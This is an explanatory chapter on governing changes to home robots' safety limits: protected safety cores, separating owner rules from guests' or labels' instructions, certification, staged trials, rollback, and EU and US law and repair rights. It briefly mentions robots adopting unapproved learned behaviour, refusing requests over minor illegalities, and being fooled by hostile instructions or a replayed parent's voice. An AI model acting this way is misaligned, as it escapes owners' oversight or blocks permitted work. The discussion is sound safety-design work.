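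## Who may change a safeguard, and who checks it afterwards

A speed limit that doesn't depend on the robot's notes protects the toddler only while the limit stays the same. The maker might raise it in the next update, a parent might raise it in a menu, or a repair shop might install software without it. The maker assessed the risks before the sale, but that assessment may not be repeated afterwards.

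### Four sources of change

| Change | Who decides | Who is likely to notice | Who could test it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's update | The maker | The maker, and owners if the robot moves differently | The maker, before release |
| Owner's setting | Whoever has the phone app | That person, but perhaps nobody else at home | The maker, in advance, if there are few settings |
| Learned behaviour | Often nobody | Perhaps nobody until something goes wrong | The robot itself, or the maker if it receives a copy |
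| Repair or modified software | The owner or repairer | The repairer, and the maker if the robot reports it | The repairer, if the maker supplies a test |

Updates are the easiest to check, because the maker can run them on test robots, compare the results with earlier ones, and delay the release. Settings are harder because ten on/off settings allow 1,024 combinations, and a maker that tests each setting separately can miss two that are dangerous only together.

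A repair can alter a safeguard even when the technician only meant to restore it. If a replacement camera points 2 degrees lower than the old one, objects 2 m away appear shifted by about 7 cm, and the robot may miscalculate the position of a stair edge by that much.

Learned behaviour is the hardest case because it may take effect without anyone approving it. For example, a robot might start carrying soup twice as fast after a parent says "I like things done quickly", even though the parent never decided that it should.

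### A protected core

The main technical answer is a small protected part of the robot that learning can't alter and that every motor command must pass through. Tsai and colleagues take this principle from computer security, where engineers call it complete mediation.

In a typical design, the core is a safety filter that runs on its own processor. The policy can send it proposed movements but can't write to the memory that holds its limits. Only an update digitally signed by the maker can change those limits.

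The core has to cover every route to the motors, including the phone app, the repair socket and remote control by an employee. To test this, Tsai and colleagues suggest sending the robot conflicting or unauthorised commands and recording which ones reach the motors. Engineers can also examine a small core of a few thousand lines of code far more thoroughly than a neural network with billions of weights.

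The core's guarantees are only as good as its measurements:

| Limit | What the core relies on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Sensors in the joints and wheels | A child runs into the robot |
| Force | Motor current or a force sensor | A tool concentrates the force on a smaller area |
| Forbidden areas | A map and an estimate of the robot's position | The estimate is wrong, so the boundary moves |

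The speed limit is the most dependable because the robot measures its own motion and needs little information about the room. The force limit's dependability varies more with what the robot is holding. Twelve newtons spread over a square centimetre of fingertip is a gentle push, but the same force on a square millimetre of knife edge produces a hundred times the pressure.

None of these limits can account for context. If a robot slowly and gently hands a knife to a toddler in a room it is allowed to enter, the core will permit every movement. Tsai and colleagues point out that a person's safety may depend on distance, force, temperature and the carried object all at once, which is hard to turn into a limit that a simple program can check.

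One compromise is to give the core a little context. Tsai and colleagues cite a design called FEARL, in which a small safety module has its own sensors and receives limited information about the scene from the large model. If that information indicates a hot drink, such a module could apply a lower speed limit. A sensible default would be to apply the lower limit to every mug until the robot has evidence that the contents are cold.

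The maker will occasionally need to change the core too, for example when engineers find a bug in it or the maker sells a heavier arm. Learning and ordinary settings should not be able to change it, but the maker needs a slow, well-tested way to update it.

### Whose instruction counts

The core can enforce a ban on entering the study, but something else has to determine who may lift it. Most vision-language-action models have no separate input for safety requirements, so a parent's rule, a guest's request and the words on a bottle can all reach the model as language. According to Tsai and colleagues, putting "never enter the study" in front of every request isn't enough, because that position doesn't guarantee the rule priority over later sentences.

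One proposal is to give the model two inputs. The protection input would specify what must stay safe, who set that requirement and how far anyone may change it. The task input would specify what the current user wants. If the owner has put the study off limits and a guest asks for a charger that is in there, the robot treats the request as a task it can't do, and the ban stays in place. A warning label can alert the robot to a hazard but can't change the rules.

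A household might apply the idea like this:

| Source | May add a restriction? | May lift a restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes, one at a time, within the maker's limits |
| Guest | Yes, until the end of the visit | No |
| Warning label | Yes, for that object | No |
| The model's own suspicion | Yes, until it has checked | Only its own, with evidence |

Developers could keep the inputs apart by tagging each piece of text by type or by processing the two inputs with separate networks. They could also add a check outside the model on who may change what. Tsai and colleagues leave open whether a model would still respect the distinction after fine-tuning or in a long conversation. Fine-tuning can weaken other kinds of caution, so the outside check is probably the part to rely on. It would also help against intruders and hostile instructions.

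Families don't have clear lines of authority. The account may belong to a son who lives elsewhere, while his mother lives with the robot and wants it to bring her tea from the kitchen, which he has made off limits to it. If she falls in the study, a guest should be able to send the robot in to help, even if that room is also off limits. Tsai and colleagues want exceptions to be narrow, so that opening one room leaves other restrictions in place, but they don't settle who should be able to grant one in an emergency. The robot may also misidentify who is speaking, particularly if a child plays it a recording of a parent.

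### Checking a robot that has learned something

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) divides a robot's decisions into three layers and considers how to check each. The reactions layer handles movement and quick responses to the surroundings. The rules layer covers what the robot must do in normal situations, including when to postpone cleaning. The principles layer covers unusual situations in which the robot may have to break a rule, for instance by sharing private health details with an ambulance crew.

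They single out newly learned behaviours as a particular challenge for home robots like the Care-O-bot. The robot needs a way to check whether a new behaviour is consistent with the regulations. It can do this offline, which puts it out of action for a while, or during use, which requires much faster methods. If a user asks for a behaviour that conflicts with the regulations, the principles layer has to decide whether to adopt it or ignore it.

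That leaves an important decision to the principles layer, which is the hardest to check. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer, although researchers had formally verified some simple ethical decisions. They also recognise that a robot that refuses requests over minor illegalities quickly loses its owner's trust. A maker could reduce the difficulty by fixing in advance the limits that no learned behaviour may cross and leaving the principles layer to judge the rest. Fisher and colleagues similarly suggest restricting the scope of learning so that it can't violate the most important properties.

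Monitoring the robot while it runs is useful but can't replace a check beforehand. As Fisher and colleagues point out, a monitor may detect a violation only after it has happened, which is too late to prevent a scald. Their framework describes what a certification procedure would need but doesn't supply one. In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

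### Tests, a slow trial and a way back

A maker can still use the usual stages of a careful software release, starting with regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new version to find anything that has stopped working. For a home robot, these would include the tests with the toddler stepping out, the full mug, and the matched pairs of safe and unsafe tasks.

The tests also have to measure useful work. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an air traffic system that prevents every collision by grounding all aircraft. New abilities need new tests. If the robot couldn't iron before, the old tests won't cover a hot iron.

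Simulation alone isn't enough for this stage. In a case study that Farrell and colleagues describe, a robot arm for grasping space debris appeared to meet some of its requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical arm exposed gaps.

The next stage is a trial in a limited number of homes at reduced speed. Halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter and gives the robot more time to respond. But a short trial can rule out only fairly common faults. If a version runs for n hours without a dangerous event, a standard approximation puts the true rate below

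3 / n per hour

with 95 percent confidence. Suppose 1,000 robots each run three hours a day for two weeks. That makes 42,000 hours, so even a perfect trial shows only that the rate is below about 71 per million hours. Showing that it is below one per million, the border between performance levels c and d, would take the same robots 1,000 days. A trial at half speed also says little about faults that appear only at full speed, so the maker should raise the speed in steps.

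A chore that one family teaches its robot is even harder to check, because the maker can't pool results from other homes. After 20 runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as one run in seven. Most of the protection for taught chores therefore has to come from limits in the core and tests in simulation.

If the trial goes badly, the robot should return to the last approved version. This is harder for a robot that has been in use in a home than for an ordinary program. The older policy may not work with the newer safety filter, so the maker has to roll back both together. The robot should keep restrictions that people have added since, such as a note about an allergy, but discard changes that loosened a safeguard. If the update fixed a dangerous fault, going back restores the fault, so the robot may have to run slowly or stay switched off until the next version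 is ready.

### EU law on machines that change

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, deals directly with machines that learn. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to CEGate's *The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). The directive therefore still applies in December 2026.

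Many household robots may fall outside the Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. This exclusion applies to a vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi. The Regulation does cover robot mowers, because the Commission's guidance on the old directive, which has a similar exclusion, doesn't class gardening machines as household appliances. One could argue either way about a humanoid that unloads the dishwasher. For risks that more specific laws don't cover, makers of consumer products must consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation.

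For machines it covers, the Machinery Regulation requires the maker's risk assessment to include foreseen software updates and how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. Its annex of safety requirements comes close to requiring a protected core. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must keep a record of new versions of its safety software for five years.

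The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess before sale. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A robot mower's camera system needs this assessment if it stops the blades when it detects a person and keeps learning in the garden. The program that chooses the mower's route doesn't need it, provided the program has no safety function.

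The Regulation never defines "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. It is unclear whether the term covers a person detector that the maker trains once and then freezes, since the detector uses machine learning but doesn't change after the sale. The Regulation's introduction exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to fit a frozen detector, but Intertek argues that "self-evolving" covers much more than many technologists assume.

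Under European Union rules, a physical or digital change that the maker didn't plan counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and makes certain new protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require altering the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the obligations of a manufacturer (Taylor Wessing, *New rules for machinery products*, 2023).

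If a repair shop installs software that doubles a mower's speed, the mower needs a sensor with a longer range. Connecting that sensor means altering the safety controls, so the shop has to assess the mower as if it had built it. Teaching a robot a new chore through the maker's app leaves the responsibility with the maker, who planned for that change. Read literally, the definition also leaves out some dangerous changes. Deleting the rule about hot drinks near children raises a risk, but the remedy is to restore the rule, which requires no new guard or extra stability.

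Under the Regulation, a private owner who substantially modifies their own machine for their own use doesn't become a manufacturer. This spares hobbyists a formal assessment, but nobody has to check the modified robot before a visitor's child comes near it.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act so that its requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which matter a great deal for a robot that learns. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German workplace safety body KAN, describes the change as contentious.

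Until then, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full from January. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised machinery standards for AI are available yet, so makers will have to work out for themselves how to show that a learning safety function is safe.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and systems meant solely for convenience or automation don't qualify. This definition may suit a program that chooses cleaning times, but it suits a humanoid's policy less well, because the maker can describe the policy as automation even though it determines how close the robot brings tea to a toddler.

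### Who pays when a changed robot hurts someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A maker that designs a robot able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For example, if a robot learns to walk faster and spills soup on a child, the maker can't escape liability merely by showing that the robot walked slowly when it left the factory.

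Makers are liable for defects caused by their own updates, and for failing to supply updates that safety requires. They aren't liable for harm caused by an owner not installing a safety update the maker supplied. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it back on the market can be liable as its manufacturer.

The United States has no equivalent law on robots that learn. According to the product-liability lawyer on Mondaq, no coherent federal framework governs home humanoids. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls, and companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, but household robots don't need approval before they go on sale.

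Injured people mostly rely on state law, which lets them claim that the design was defective, that the individual robot was badly made or that the maker failed to warn them. The lawyer expects courts to struggle to define the "design" of a robot whose behaviour changes after purchase. An influential statement of US law from 1965 makes sellers liable for products that reach the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". A robot may well arrive unchanged and become dangerous later, so an injured person might have to argue that the way it learns was already defective on delivery.

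The lawyer thinks failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring. Even then, the injured person would need the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the exact version of the model that was running. A robot that overwrites its weights every night without keeping copies could destroy that evidence before anyone asks for it. The maker may argue that the owner misused the robot or failed to supervise it, and the AI model's supplier may blame the arm's manufacturer.

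### Locked settings and the freedom to repair

Liability gives makers a strong reason to lock safety settings. A locked robot is also easier to test, because the maker knows which version is in every home. The best argument for locks is that the person who changes a setting often isn't the one who gets hurt.

Owners have good reasons to want control, though. If the maker goes out of business, a locked robot may never get another safety fix. A maker can also use locks to shut out independent repairers or rival batteries, with safety as the excuse. Some people need settings the maker didn't plan for. A wheelchair user, for example, may want the arm to pass closer than its standard distance. Locks can even make a home less safe if people have no approved way to stop a nuisance and work around the safeguard instead, as the vacuum owners did when they covered their cliff sensors.

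US copyright law treats repair and modification differently. A current exemption lets people bypass software locks on consumer devices to diagnose, maintain or repair them. Repair means restoring a device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them. Replacing a robot's worn-out camera fits this definition, but raising its speed limit doesn't.

That is a reasonable line for safety too, as long as the locked part is small. With a protected core that limits speed and force, owners could install their own policies, teach the robot unusual chores and change most settings without removing those limits. They would still need separate protection against hazards the core can't detect, such as hot drinks and knives, so an unapproved policy might have to run without access to either.

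For repairs, the maker could publish a test that any workshop can run. After fitting a new camera, the technician would place a marked target 2 m in front of the robot, and the core would allow full speed only if the robot located the target accurately. The test would detect a camera mounted 2 degrees too low. The maker could also deposit the signing keys and test software with an independent organisation, which would release them to a qualified successor if the maker stopped supporting the robot.
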